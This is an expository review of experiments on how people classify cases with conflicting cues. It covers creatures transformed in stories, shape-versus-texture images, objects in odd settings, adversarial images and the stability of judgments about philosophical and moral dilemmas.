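The researchers gave 32 Princeton students 16 short stories. In one, an animal that looked and acted like a hummingbird changed, through either toxic contamination or natural development, until it looked and acted like a bee. Its offspring looked and acted like hummingbirds. The students rated the animal either before or after the change, judging how typical it was of each kind and which kind it was more likely to be. After contamination, the averages were 8.5 for typicality and 4.8 for membership, which replicated Rips's result.

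Most students had a definite answer and applied it from one story to the next, but they disagreed with one another. Twelve consistently judged that a contaminated animal had become the new kind, and the other 20 judged that it had not. Random answers would have put no more than 12 of the 32 students into one of four consistent patterns, but 26 fit one. The average of 4.8 therefore described hardly anyone's view.

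Those who thought contamination left the animal's kind unchanged still disagreed about natural development. Nine said the animal belonged to its original kind throughout its life, five said it had belonged to the adult kind all along, and three changed its name as it grew, much as people do with caterpillars and butterflies. The remaining three did not clearly fit any of these patterns. Only the group of five gave the pair of answers that Rips had taken to be typical.

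The students' reasons help to explain the division. One who kept to the original kind wrote that "genetics say it's a walrus" because the offspring were still walruses. Students who accepted the new kind pointed to the animal's looks and behaviour, but ten of the twelve also mentioned deeper features or causes at some point. They may have inferred that an animal which now behaves like a bee must have changed inside as well. Or they may have been choosing the most useful name, with no view about the animal's inner nature. The researchers doubt this second explanation but admit that it fits the pattern of answers.

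### How the task changed the answers

To test the objection that answering both questions encourages different answers, the researchers reran the stories with 48 new Princeton students, each of whom answered only one type of question. The difference between typicality and membership answers disappeared. In a third experiment, 93 students at the University of Georgia chose one of the two kinds for each animal before and after the change. Half of them read stories that left out the offspring.

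| What students did | Went by appearance and behaviour | Kept the original kind after contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Rated typicality and membership | 12 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
| Rated only which kind the animal was "more likely to be" | 8 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Rated only which kind it was "more of" | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Chose a kind before and after the change | 37 of 46 | 6 of 46 |
| Did the same without reading about offspring | 46 of 47 | 1 of 47 |

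The table includes only students who showed a consistent pattern across both types of story, so its rows do not add up to the full group sizes.

In the third experiment, students chose the new kind for 84% of the changed animals, and for 95% when the stories did not mention offspring. Hampton and colleagues had expected that having to say outright that an animal had changed from a horse into a zebra would make students reluctant to say it. They could not explain the shift from the earlier experiments. The third experiment had replaced the scale with a choice between two labels, but it had also used a computer instead of paper and taken place at a different university.

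Agreement was therefore much higher in the third experiment than in the first, although the stories were the same. On an item where 84% choose the new kind, two people agree 73% of the time. But an essentialist who considered the original kind correct would say that they mostly agreed on the wrong label. The students were also slightly less confident about the changed animal's kind when its offspring conflicted with its appearance, averaging 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 when the stories left the offspring out.

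Instructions that specify what to consider can make different kinds of judgment agree. Robert Goldstone reported an unpublished experiment in which people judged the similarity of Rips's animals after reading instructions to consider all the available information. Their similarity judgments then no longer differed from their category judgments. Charles Kalish found a comparable result when people judged how typical an animal was "biologically speaking".

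The cause of a change also affects how people judge it. Frank Keil found that older children still called a horse a horse after someone painted stripes on it. People who disagree about the contaminated animal, whose behaviour also changed, could well agree about the painted one.

None of these experiments tested the same person on the same story on another day. The students were consistent across stories within a session, so they were probably not guessing, but Hampton and colleagues leave open whether a student who classifies an animal by its offspring would do so again in a different setting.

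### Change by small steps

Rips's result is a problem for theories of similarity only if similarity means comparing the final animal directly with the original kind. A defender could reply that the stages in between also count. If an animal with features A, A, A, A becomes A, A, C, C and then C, C, C, C, its final form shares no features with the original, but each stage shares half its features with the next. If so, people should be more willing to keep the old name when they see the intermediate stage.

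Pothos, Hahn and Prat-Sala (2009), in *Similarity chains in the transformational paradigm*, tested this reply. They argued that essentialists should expect the reverse for familiar animals, because people know that species evolve gradually over generations, so a slow change would suggest that the animal's essence had changed too. In two experiments, students saw diagrams of imaginary space creatures called Tristals. In two others, they read about crows affected by a factory accident. In each case, one group learned of a sudden change and another of a gradual one, and both groups said whether the altered creatures were still Tristals or crows.

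| Creatures | Still the same kind after a gradual change | Still the same kind after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| Tristals themselves | 21 of 31 (68%) | 13 of 31 (42%) |
| Offspring of Tristals | 33 of 47 (70%) | 14 of 37 (38%) |
| Descendants of crows | 10 of 23 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Descendants of crows, with a question about the intermediate stage | 9 of 50 (18%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |

Seeing intermediate creatures made people more likely to classify the final ones as Tristals, but less likely to classify them as crows. Pothos and colleagues conclude that people rely on resemblance for creatures they know nothing about and on beliefs about essences for creatures they know. In the last experiment, 50 of the 51 students in the gradual group called the intermediate creatures crows, but 41 of those 50 then decided that the final ones were not crows.

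The conclusion about essences is less secure than the numbers. The students saw pictures of the Tristals but only read about the crows. When the researchers showed pictures of crows turning into a blend of dog and bear, nearly everyone said the final animal was no longer a crow, whether the change was gradual or sudden. The crow stories also differed in more than speed. The crows changed in a single generation in the sudden version but went on changing for several in the gradual one, which may have suggested a more thorough transformation. Finally, students may take a second question about the same animals as a hint that their answer should change.

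Whichever explanation is right, the swings are large. Among the students who read about crows in the last experiment, the majority moved from one label to the other, although the final animals were much the same. In that case, how the features came to conflict mattered more than the features themselves.

### What invented stories and student volunteers can show

Hampton objects that people's reasoning about a bird that becomes an insect may be peculiar to such stories, because most real things fall clearly into one category and stay there. Pothos and colleagues quote a defence by Rips and two co-workers, who want to know what people think is necessarily true of an object, not just customarily true, and say that only strange cases can reveal the difference. Hampton's objection is a good one when the question is how people sort everyday things, but it has much less force when the question is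 how they label constructed conflicts, which are also strange and new to the person labelling them.

A more serious difficulty is that a short story leaves out many details. A student who reads that a hummingbird now looks and acts like a bee has to decide whether its organs and genes have changed. Two students can give different labels because they imagined different animals, even if they would agree about any one animal they could examine. The experiments don't show whether students disagreed for this reason or because they use the word "bee" differently.

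Most participants were university students in the United States, Britain and Belgium, and many took part for course credit. Their answers show that some people go by offspring, others go by appearance, and some reject both labels and call the animal a hybrid, but they are a poor guide to how common each approach is in the wider population. Even among American students who read the same stories, the share who went by appearance ranged from 38% to 80%. Biologists might agree much more than students do about a crab with lobster offspring, or they might disagree for more elaborate reasons.

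These stories also have no established correct answers. Nobody can say whether the Leuven students were right to reject the hybrid crab, because no biologist has ever had to classify one. The experiments can measure how far people agree, but not how often they choose the intended label. To measure that, the experimenter has to decide in advance which feature determines the label and make sure participants know it.

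### When people have learned which feature counts

In another experiment, Rips asked a question that comes closer to having a correct answer. People had to judge a round object whose diameter was halfway between those of the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza. Thibaut and Dupont (1997), in *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments*, explain that the mint fixes the size of a quarter by law, so a three-inch object cannot be one, while pizzas come in many sizes. Across all of Rips's pairs of this type, 63% of people put the object in the variable-size category, but 69% of those who judged similarity found it more similar to the fixed-size category.

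Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994. When the description gave only the object's size, 67% of people chose the variable category, close to Rips's figure. When it also included a feature characteristic of the fixed category, such as the round object being silver, 77% chose the fixed category. The added feature was irrelevant to the rule, but it led most people to the wrong answer, even though the instructions encouraged them to classify by a rule.

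Thibaut and Dupont suspected that the outcome depends on how the categories are structured, so they taught 22 students in Liège to sort unfamiliar shapes into two categories. Each shape had four "legs". In one category, a single leg stood apart from a group of three, and in the other, the legs stood in two pairs. Most shapes also had a conspicuous top typical of their category, either rounded like a mushroom or angular. The students guessed each shape's category, learned whether they were right, and continued until they had gone through the whole set twice without a mistake.

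The students then saw new shapes, including ten contradictory ones that combined the legs of one category with the top of the other. They rated which category each shape belonged to on a scale from 1 to 7, and their average rating for the contradictory shapes was close to the end that matched the legs. Half of the students, eleven people, had never seen a contradictory shape during training, and they also classified by the legs. Ten of those eleven said that the contradictory shapes looked more like the category they had just ruled out, so they knew that the tops matched the other category.

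The training probably helps explain the contrast with the silver object. In each category, four of every ten training shapes had a top that also occurred in the other category, so a student who went by the tops alone would have kept making mistakes on those shapes and could not have finished. Every student therefore had to find the feature that worked without exception before seeing the contradictory shapes.

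## Experiments with images whose cues conflict

With an image, people don't have to imagine a strange animal or object, but the image may show one of the cues poorly. If people then disagree or don't choose the intended label, the cause may be the image rather than their judgment.

### The shape of one thing and the texture of another

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one kind of object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 such images to find out whether people and image classifiers rely on the same cue. They started with 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, from 16 categories such as cats, bottles and trucks. Few manufactured objects have a texture of their own, so for these they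 used pictures of many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side. They then merged one photograph of each type using style transfer, which adjusts a new image until, as measured by a neural network, its layout matches the object photograph and its fine patterns match the texture photograph.

Ten volunteers saw each image for 200 milliseconds (the paper's main text gives 300, but its appendix gives 200), followed by a burst of visual noise. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions told them to click on the category they saw, to guess if unsure, and that there was no right or wrong answer. The experiment therefore measured which cue people use when they haven't been given an intended label.

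Of people's answers that matched either cue, 95.9% matched the shape, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard classifier. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) lists how often each volunteer chose the shape out of all trials. The average was 78%, with a range from 62% to 86%. Together, the 95.9% and 78% figures imply that people chose the texture on about 3% of trials and chose something else or ran out of time on about 19%.

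The 2020 paper also tests whether the volunteers failed on the same images. It scores each answer as matching the shape or not, and the average kappa between two volunteers was 0.33. At their average success rate, two volunteers would both find the shape or both miss it on about 77% of images, compared with 65% by chance. The failures probably came from both the images and lapses of attention. If the images alone had caused them, everyone would have failed on the same ones and kappa would have been close to 1. If they had all been lapses of attention, kappa would have been close to 0.

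Two more groups of ten saw the same images but were told which cue to use. Volunteers told to ignore the texture and choose the shape answered almost exactly as the first group had. Those told to ignore the shape and choose the texture responded more slowly, with a median of 942 milliseconds compared with 827, and still showed a substantial bias towards shape. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape. Yet the volunteers who named expressions had very little trouble ignoring a word printed across the face. Part of the difference may be that the face and the word were both easy to see, whereas volunteers may have been unable to make out some of the textures.

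Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise another objection in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The icons on the answer screen were silhouettes, so a volunteer who was unsure which cue to use could match outlines. They also note that the transferred texture often carries colours and bits of shape, and that it fills the background as well as the object.

For their own experiment, they replaced the icons with words, added a "not clear" button and removed the conflict between cues. Twenty participants saw ordinary photographs with one cue weakened at a time. Participants named 97% of the unaltered photographs correctly. They kept 98% of that accuracy after smoothing removed the texture, and 96.5% after the researchers cut each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. Accuracy fell substantially only with a six-by-six shuffle, to 76% of its original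 level.

People could evidently do without much of the texture or much of the overall shape, as long as the rest of the picture was intact. This doesn't show which cue they would follow if the two disagreed, because a person can do without a cue and still prefer it. Burgert and colleagues also didn't show people the original conflicting images with words in place of icons, so the effect of the icons is uncertain.

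### When one of the two cues is missing

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked whether people can recognize both cues in the original images. They also built a new set of images, REFINED-BIAS, in which each cue is meant to be easy to recognize. Of their 88 participants, 22 worked on the original images and 66 on the new ones. Each answered 100 questions, half about shape and half about texture, after looking at three sample photographs from each category. The table gives their average accuracy and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people.

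| Images | Cue to name | Correct | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cue-conflict images | Shape | 78% | 0.73 |
| Original cue-conflict images | Texture | 42% | 0.29 |
| New set | Shape | 99% | 0.98 |
| New set | Texture | 87% | 0.80 |

Everyone was asked to name the texture, and they still disagreed about what it was. The low kappa for texture therefore doesn't reflect some people going by texture and others by shape. The participants' wrong labels came from a lack of information, which a clearer instruction would not have supplied.

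Kim and colleagues blame the way the images were made. Style transfer separates "shape" from "texture" according to what a neural network computes, which need not match what people mean by the words. To test this, they compared how well classifiers recognized each category in the cue-conflict images, in silhouettes and in line drawings. Categories whose shapes were easy to recognize in the cue-conflict images also tended to be easy in line drawings, but not in silhouettes, which suggests that style transfer preserves edges better than overall form. How well classifiers recognized the transferred textures was also related to how well they recognized pure shapes, so the textures probably contained some shape information.

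Style transfer also gives the maker no control over how strongly each cue appears. In one image, an elephant texture obscures the shape of a keyboard, and in another, a clock texture hides a bear. The choice of categories made the problem worse. They came from research on how well people and machines recognize degraded pictures, where large, rigid objects with clear outlines work well. But the plain metal surface of a car or a boat has little texture to identify it by.

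For the new set, Kim and colleagues chose ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and cheetahs. They drew each shape as white contours on a black background, and made each texture by rearranging small patches from inside the object. They then inspected the images and discarded any that did not show the intended cue.

The improvement from 0.29 to 0.80 has several causes. The researchers picked categories that people can recognize by one cue, so a cheetah's coat would probably have produced good agreement in the old format too. People who saw the original images also had to name both cues in the same picture, whereas each new image shows only one cue and so contains no conflict. The groups were unequal in size, and both grew out of the researchers' laboratory as participants passed the survey link to people they knew.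 The order of the questions seems to have mattered little, since eleven people who did the texture half of the new survey first scored 96% on shape and 91% on texture.

People agree almost perfectly about a shape, and well about a texture, when a picture in the new set shows it clearly and shows nothing else. These results can't show how people would label a clear shape combined with an equally clear texture.

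The accuracy figures for the original images help with the older question of whether people prefer shape. Suppose that people can recognize the shape in 78% of images and the texture in 42%, and that the two are independent. Both cues are then recognizable in 33% of images, only the shape in 45% and only the texture in 9%. Someone with no preference, who picks at random when both are recognizable, would choose the shape in 71% of the answers that match a cue. That figure would be 50% if the two cues were equally recognizable, so the faulty images exaggerate the preference for shape.

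Unrecognizable textures don't explain all of the preference for shape, though. For people without a preference to choose shape 95.9% of the time, as observed, the texture would have to be recognizable in only about 5% of images. With the short viewing time, people may have missed some textures that Kim and colleagues' participants could recognize, but they would have had to miss nearly all of them. People also favoured shape in a control experiment that avoided style transfer. Geirhos and colleagues cut silhouettes out of plain texture photographs, so that an elephant's skin might fill the outline of a cat, and showed them to 32 new volunteers. The preference for shape is probably real, but its size depends heavily on how the images are built.

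### Objects in the wrong setting

An object can also conflict with its surroundings, like a microwave in a bathroom. The correct label is still "microwave," because the surroundings are only a clue to what the object is. That clue is most useful when the object itself is hard to make out.

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, measured how much people rely on context to recognize objects. They recruited 80 online workers for each of ten experiments. A box marked the position of an object, the picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the worker typed one word for the object. An answer counted as correct if it matched any word other people had used for the object when they saw it in its original photograph with no time limit.

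In one experiment, researchers cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into other scenes, some suitable and some not. *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports the workers' accuracy by object size, measured in degrees of the visual field.

| Size of object | Original photograph | Object alone | Pasted into a suitable scene | Pasted into an unsuitable scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
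| Up to 1° | 56% | 10% | 19% | 6% |
| About 2° | 67% | 39% | 49% | 22% |
| About 4° | 79% | 62% | 66% | 39% |
| About 8° | 89% | 77% | 71% | 59% |

For the largest objects, accuracy is 30 percentage points lower in the last column, where the setting is odd, than in the first. Just pasting the object into a suitable scene lowers accuracy by 18 points, because cutting and pasting leaves unnatural edges and objects of the wrong relative size. The odd setting accounts for the remaining 12 or so. For the two middle sizes, the odd setting lowers accuracy by 26 or 27 points, more than the pasting does.

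At every size, people did better when the object was shown alone than when it was shown in unsuitable surroundings. The percentages do not show whether people who answered wrongly named something that would have fitted the scene or couldn't tell what they had seen.

Bomatter and colleagues avoided the problems of pasting by rendering scenes in a virtual apartment, where they could move objects without leaving traces of editing. They raised objects 25 centimetres into the air, put them in unlikely rooms, did both at once, or made them two to four times larger. Each change lowered accuracy compared with the normal scene. The drop for enlarged objects is the most surprising, because larger objects are usually easier to recognize. People recognized small objects less accurately when the objects floated in an unlikely place than when they appeared on a blank background. Since the pictures had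 no pasted edges, people's expectations must have caused at least some of the errors.

### How long people look

Most of these experiments showed each picture for 200 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy was much the same at 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds. When a noise pattern followed the picture after 50 to 100 milliseconds, the surroundings helped people less, but after 200 milliseconds the noise made no difference. The benefit of context therefore seems to need some processing after the first glimpse. Professional labelers can usually look at a picture for several seconds, so we can infer little from these results about how people would judge pictures with time to look around.

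Experiments with longer exposures suggest that the benefit of extra time depends on how much the picture shows. In an ordinary recognition task in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), people who saw each picture for 100 milliseconds reached about 92% of the accuracy they had at two seconds. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) used minimal images, which are fragments of photographs so small that people can only just recognize them. Recognition rose from 32% at 200 milliseconds to 46% at half a second, 54% at one second and 59% at two, and was higher still with no time limit.

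Many cue-conflict images and images of small objects in odd places are probably more like the fragments than like the ordinary pictures. If so, an annotator with time to look would make fewer errors than these volunteers did. More time would not settle every case, however, because an annotator who can see both cues in an image of a cat with elephant skin still has to decide which one the label should follow.

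People who have plenty of time may also disagree about whether something is odd. For *CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025), a collection of real photographs and screenshots from Reddit, five online workers described what was wrong with each image. Experts then merged and corrected the descriptions, and three annotators rated each oddity. The annotators agreed moderately well on how urgently an oddity needed attention, with a score of 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that suits ratings on a scale, but they agreed less on how surprising it was. These scores probably overstate how much people agree, because the researchers had already discarded images with unclear content and the annotators rated only oddities that experts had identified.

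### Pictures altered to mislead a classifier

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered or generated to make a classifier give the wrong label. In an altered photograph of a dog, the visible animal supports the label "dog", but a faint added pattern leads the classifier to a different label. Researchers disagree about whether people respond to that pattern too.

Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that alterations designed to mislead several image classifiers at once also misled people under severe time pressure. The researchers showed people the altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". People made more errors than when the same alteration was upside down, which disturbs the photograph about as much but no longer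 forms the misleading pattern. When a photograph showed neither of the two labelled things, people chose the label that the alteration favoured more often than chance.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) set no time limit and asked people to guess which label a classifier had given each image. Many of the images were abstract patterns that the classifier confidently labeled as familiar objects, such as yellow and black stripes labeled as a school bus. With two labels to choose from, 98% of participants picked the classifier's label more often than chance.

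However, that percentage counts people, so someone who barely beats chance counts as much as someone who is always right. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and counted choices instead. The last column of the table shows their averages, corrected for chance with the same formula as kappa.

| Labels offered | Chose the machine's label | Expected by chance | Corrected for chance |
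|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's label and a random one | 74% | 50% | 0.48 |
| The machine's first and second choices | 62% | 50% | 0.24 |
| All 48 labels | 10% | 2% | 0.08 |

The patterns came from the same set each time, so the labels offered account for much of the change. Someone can choose "school bus" over an unrelated label because the stripes have the right colours, without thinking that the picture looks much like a bus. In new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues offered alternative labels that also resembled the pattern, and agreement with the machine fell almost to chance. Agreement also depended on which images they selected, and there was none for some methods of generating the images.

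In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also tested altered photographs, but without a time limit. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, each altered to push a classifier towards a different label, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255.

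Such alterations can therefore influence people even without time pressure, but what that influence means depends heavily on the question people are asked. When two pictures look almost identical and neither shows a cat, a very faint resemblance to a cat can decide which one a person picks. The same person could name the object in either picture without hesitation if shown it alone.

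## Surveys on thought experiments and moral dilemmas

Philosophers construct examples whose features conflict because rival theories usually agree about ordinary ones. Hedonists hold that pleasure makes a life good, while desire-satisfaction theorists hold that getting what one wants does. People usually enjoy getting what they want, so most real lives can't show which theory is right. Robert Nozick described an experience machine, which would fill someone's life with pleasure by giving them experiences that only seem real. A person who plugs in permanently, and forgets having done so, has the pleasure but never achieves what they wanted to achieve. Many philosophers judge this life to be worse than one that feels the same outside the machine, so they reject simple hedonism.

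Their conclusion is only as good as that judgment. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), the philosopher Edouard Machery argued that judgments about cases like this one are mostly unreliable. Dixon (2024), in *X-Phi within its proper bounds*, sets out the argument in five steps, which in plainer words are:

1. Unreliable judgments are very poor evidence.
2. Surveys show that judgments about most of the philosophical cases tested so far are unreliable.
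3. If so, judgments about most other philosophical cases are probably unreliable too.
4. When most judgments of some kind are probably very poor evidence, people should suspend judgment, except where they know that a particular judgment is an exception.
5. So philosophers should suspend judgment about a philosophical case unless they know that it produces reliable judgments.

The third step goes beyond the evidence, and Machery defends it by proposing a cause for the survey results. Philosophical cases tend to have three "disturbing characteristics". They describe unusual situations, which people rarely meet or read about. They separate properties that normally go together. Their stories are also hard to disentangle from the point at issue, so people may respond to a vivid detail instead. Everyday situations lack these characteristics, and Machery does not doubt everyday judgments about knowledge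 or right action. In *Responses to Herman Cappelen and Jennifer Nado*, Machery (2020) uses the same cause to argue that the survey results extend to every case with the characteristics that produced them.

If he is right, his argument casts doubt on much more than philosophy. A crab with lobster offspring is unusual and separates properties that normally go together.

### What the surveys found

Machery calls a way of judging reliable if it tends to produce a large proportion of true judgments. Surveys cannot measure that proportion for thought experiments such as the experience machine, because nobody has a set of correct answers to compare the responses with. But they can show that answers depend on something that should make no difference, such as the respondent's gender or the order of the questions. If two groups give opposite answers, one group must be wrong, unless they understand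 the question differently.

Dixon cites an unpublished survey by Olivola and colleagues in which South Koreans were over 200% more likely to plug into the machine, and men were about twice as likely as women. These ratios do not show whether the groups' majorities disagree. If 5% of one group and 15% of another would plug in, most people in both groups would refuse, whereas the majorities would disagree if the figures were 25% and 75%.

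Framing also affects how people respond to the experience machine thought experiment. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine, and many were unwilling to leave. They may have been choosing to keep whatever life they had, in which case their answers are weak evidence about whether pleasure is enough for a good life.

Later surveys did not replicate the best-known finding about culture. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich tested a Gettier case, a story in which someone has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck. Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. Unknown to Bob, the Buick was stolen and Jill replaced it with a different American car. About 26% of 66 Western students said that Bob really knew that Jill drives an American car, compared with 57%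 of 23 East Asian students. Surveys by Hamid Seyedsayamdost and by Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan found no such difference.

Philosophers still disagree about how much philosophical judgments differ across groups. Joshua Knobe cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants as evidence that they are surprisingly similar. In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2021) accused him of picking favourable studies and listed many that had found differences. They list a survey of Gettier cases with 2,230 participants for differences by personality, age and reflection, not culture. They also list a survey of 8,778 people, though its title describes moral judgments as "robust" across gender, education, politics and religion.

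Both sides can be right about that last survey, because even a very small difference can be statistically significant in a sample that large. If half of the 8,778 respondents were women, a gap of about two percentage points on an evenly split question would be significant. Even a large gap explains little of the disagreement between individuals. If 40% of women and 60% of men say yes, two women agree 52% of the time, and a woman and a man agree 48% of the time.

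An order effect occurs when people judge the same case differently depending on which case they read before it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, cite several studies in which morally irrelevant influences affected professional moral philosophers as well as other people. *On an Alleged Truth/Falsity Asymmetry in Context Shifting Experiments* points to evidence that people also judge a case quite differently when they see it beside a contrasting one.

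### Cases that are strange but easy

Strangeness alone does not make a case hard to judge. Cappelen, in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, observes that nobody has met an orange elephant, yet people easily judge whether an imaginary one is small, sick or running. Machery had answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that the colour is not "germane" to getting the answer right. Cappelen replies by asking how many elephants are orange if a room contains two pink elephants, one orange elephant and one grey one, and seven more orange elephants walk in. People can easily answer eight, even though the
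situation is unfamiliar and the colour is essential to the question.

The elephants separate two properties that normally go together, being an elephant and being grey, but these don't suggest different answers to the question. A smiling face with the word SAD across it is a harder test, because its cues do suggest different answers. Volunteers told to name the expression still rarely got such pictures wrong. So people can judge a case reliably even when it is unusual and its features conflict.

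Machery could reply that a philosopher can't tell people which feature to judge by. If people had to judge lives in the experience machine by pleasure alone, they would all give the same answer, but the instruction would assume the theory that the case was meant to test. This reply saves part of his argument, but it attributes the unreliability to people not knowing which feature should decide, rather than to the strangeness of the example. Even a very strange example would not be a problem if the question made that clear.

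Machery's explanation also needs evidence that people judge everyday cases more reliably. If they are just as easily swayed in those cases, the disturbing characteristics don't explain why they are swayed. Lewis (2018), in a review of *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, objects that Machery asserts this difference without evidence, and that surveys had examined only a limited number of philosophical cases, few of them systematically.

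Some later evidence suggests that contrived scenarios are not the only cause of order effects. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* used plausible or actual civil and criminal cases instead, mostly of a type that laypeople decide in real life. The order of the cases still affected participants' decisions. The cases were paired because they were similar but tend to provoke different reactions, so they were not typical legal decisions, but they were not outlandish either. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* (2018) concludes that order effects are most noticeable when a judgment is difficult. Difficulty would explain why people waver over a realistic court case but not over an outlandish case that is easy to judge, such as one about orange elephants.

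*Are Gettier cases disturbing?* raises a similar doubt about Gettier cases, arguing that they typically have none of Machery's three characteristics. The story of Jill's car partly supports this, since thieves steal cars and people replace them.

Two other critics argue that Machery's conclusion undermines his own premises. Strohminger, in a review of *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, notes that Machery defines the use of cases so broadly that it seems to include his own judgments about what the surveys show. If he narrowed the definition to examples like the experience machine, his advice would change philosophy much less than he intends, because many of the field's most influential works make little use of examples.

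Dixon argues that Machery can't support his first and fourth steps without relying on the kinds of judgment he rejects. Dixon cites a 2016 survey in which John Turri asked people about Alvin, who is very unreliable at remembering directions but makes the correct turn on the way to a pharmacy. Of the participants who read this story, 77% said Alvin knew he should turn there. If surveys of the public count against philosophers, this one seems to count against the assumption that unreliable judgments are always very poor evidence.

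These objections are strong against a general scepticism about philosophy, but a survey in which people's answers change with the order of the questions is still evidence about how reliable those answers are. Dixon accepts that such surveys may show philosophers that they need to formulate cases carefully.

### Asking the same moral question again

Few of these surveys repeated a question with the same person on another day. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did so with six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone could save five people by causing the death of one. They analysed answers from 288 people, nearly all British, who judged the dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. They changed the characters' names the second time to make the stories harder to recognize. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it".

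On average, 14% of answers reversed, moving from one side of the scale to the other, and another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The reversal rate ranged from 8% on the most stable dilemma to 20% on the least stable. The average reversal covered about three and a half points, which is more than a slight adjustment around the middle.

Nearly everyone seems to have been liable to reverse an answer on some dilemma, so the reversals did not come from a few careless people. If everyone had a 14% chance of reversing each answer, about 40% of participants would reverse none of the six and about 20% would reverse two or more. The actual figures were 46% and 21%.

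Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third week. People who had reversed an answer between the first two weeks had about five times the odds of changing it in the third as people who had kept theirs. A second change would return them to their original side, whereas an answer changed for a good reason should last. This comparison doesn't show how many changes lasted, and some probably did. But only 16% of participants reported changing their minds after thinking about or discussing a dilemma, and those of them who had actually reversed an answer made less than a fifth of the reversals.

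It is less clear whether dilemmas are unusually unstable. The correlation between the two weeks' ratings averaged 0.66, within the range for other moral questionnaires. But those questionnaires differ in their scales and delays, and many combine answers to several questions, which averages out some of the noise.

Giving the same people easy and hard versions of one task is a better way to test whether judgments change more on hard cases. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had online participants choose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six pairs of patients in every session, varying the patients' positions on the screen and the order of their features. They designed three of these pairs to be easy and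 three to be contested.

In the larger of their two experiments, with 52 people analysed, one contested pair had a first patient who would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. The two also differed in weight and in how many hours they would be able to work. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time. Across the three contested pairs, participants departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time, compared with 1% or less for the easy pairs.

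In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with many more people. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. In the easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest, each patient had the advantage on half of the features that differed.

| Study | People analysed | Measure of change | Easier questions | Harder questions |
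|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 288 | Moved to the opposite side a week later | 8% | 20% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, smaller experiment | 19 | Departed from own usual choice | 1% or less | 5–10% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, larger experiment | 52 | Departed from own usual choice | 1% or less | 12–14% |
| Keswani and colleagues | 404 | Departed from own usual choice | about 6% | about 20% |

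(For the dilemmas, "easier" and "harder" mean only the most and least stable of the six.)

Two answers from one person differ more often than a single answer departs from that person's usual choice, because either answer may be the unusual one. The averages and spreads in the larger experiment by Boerstler and colleagues imply that two of a person's answers to a contested pair would differ about 20% of the time, while two different people would disagree about half the time on the 53% pair. In the threshold model, the 20% rate would make r, the correlation between a person's margins on two occasions, about 0.8, compared with 0.59 for the least stable everyday categories. Most of the division over the 53% pair therefore came from lasting differences between people.

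### Why close calls change

The number of conflicting features does not explain the instability. In the larger experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, the patients in one of the easy pairs differed in all five features, one of which favoured the less popular patient, yet participants made their usual choice 99% of the time. They were much less consistent on the contested pairs, where the patients also differed in five features.

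Stability depended more on how evenly the considerations balanced for the person judging. Keswani and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then used those weights to score each patient. On contested pairs, people's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer (the gap between scores correlated with stability at 0.43). They found the same relationship when they estimated the weights only from pairs that did not repeat, so the inconsistent answers themselves could not have produced it.

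People seem to have changed their answers because they found the decision hard, rather than because they rushed or pressed the wrong button. On the pair that split 53% to 47%, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. They also had to confirm each choice in a window, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time.

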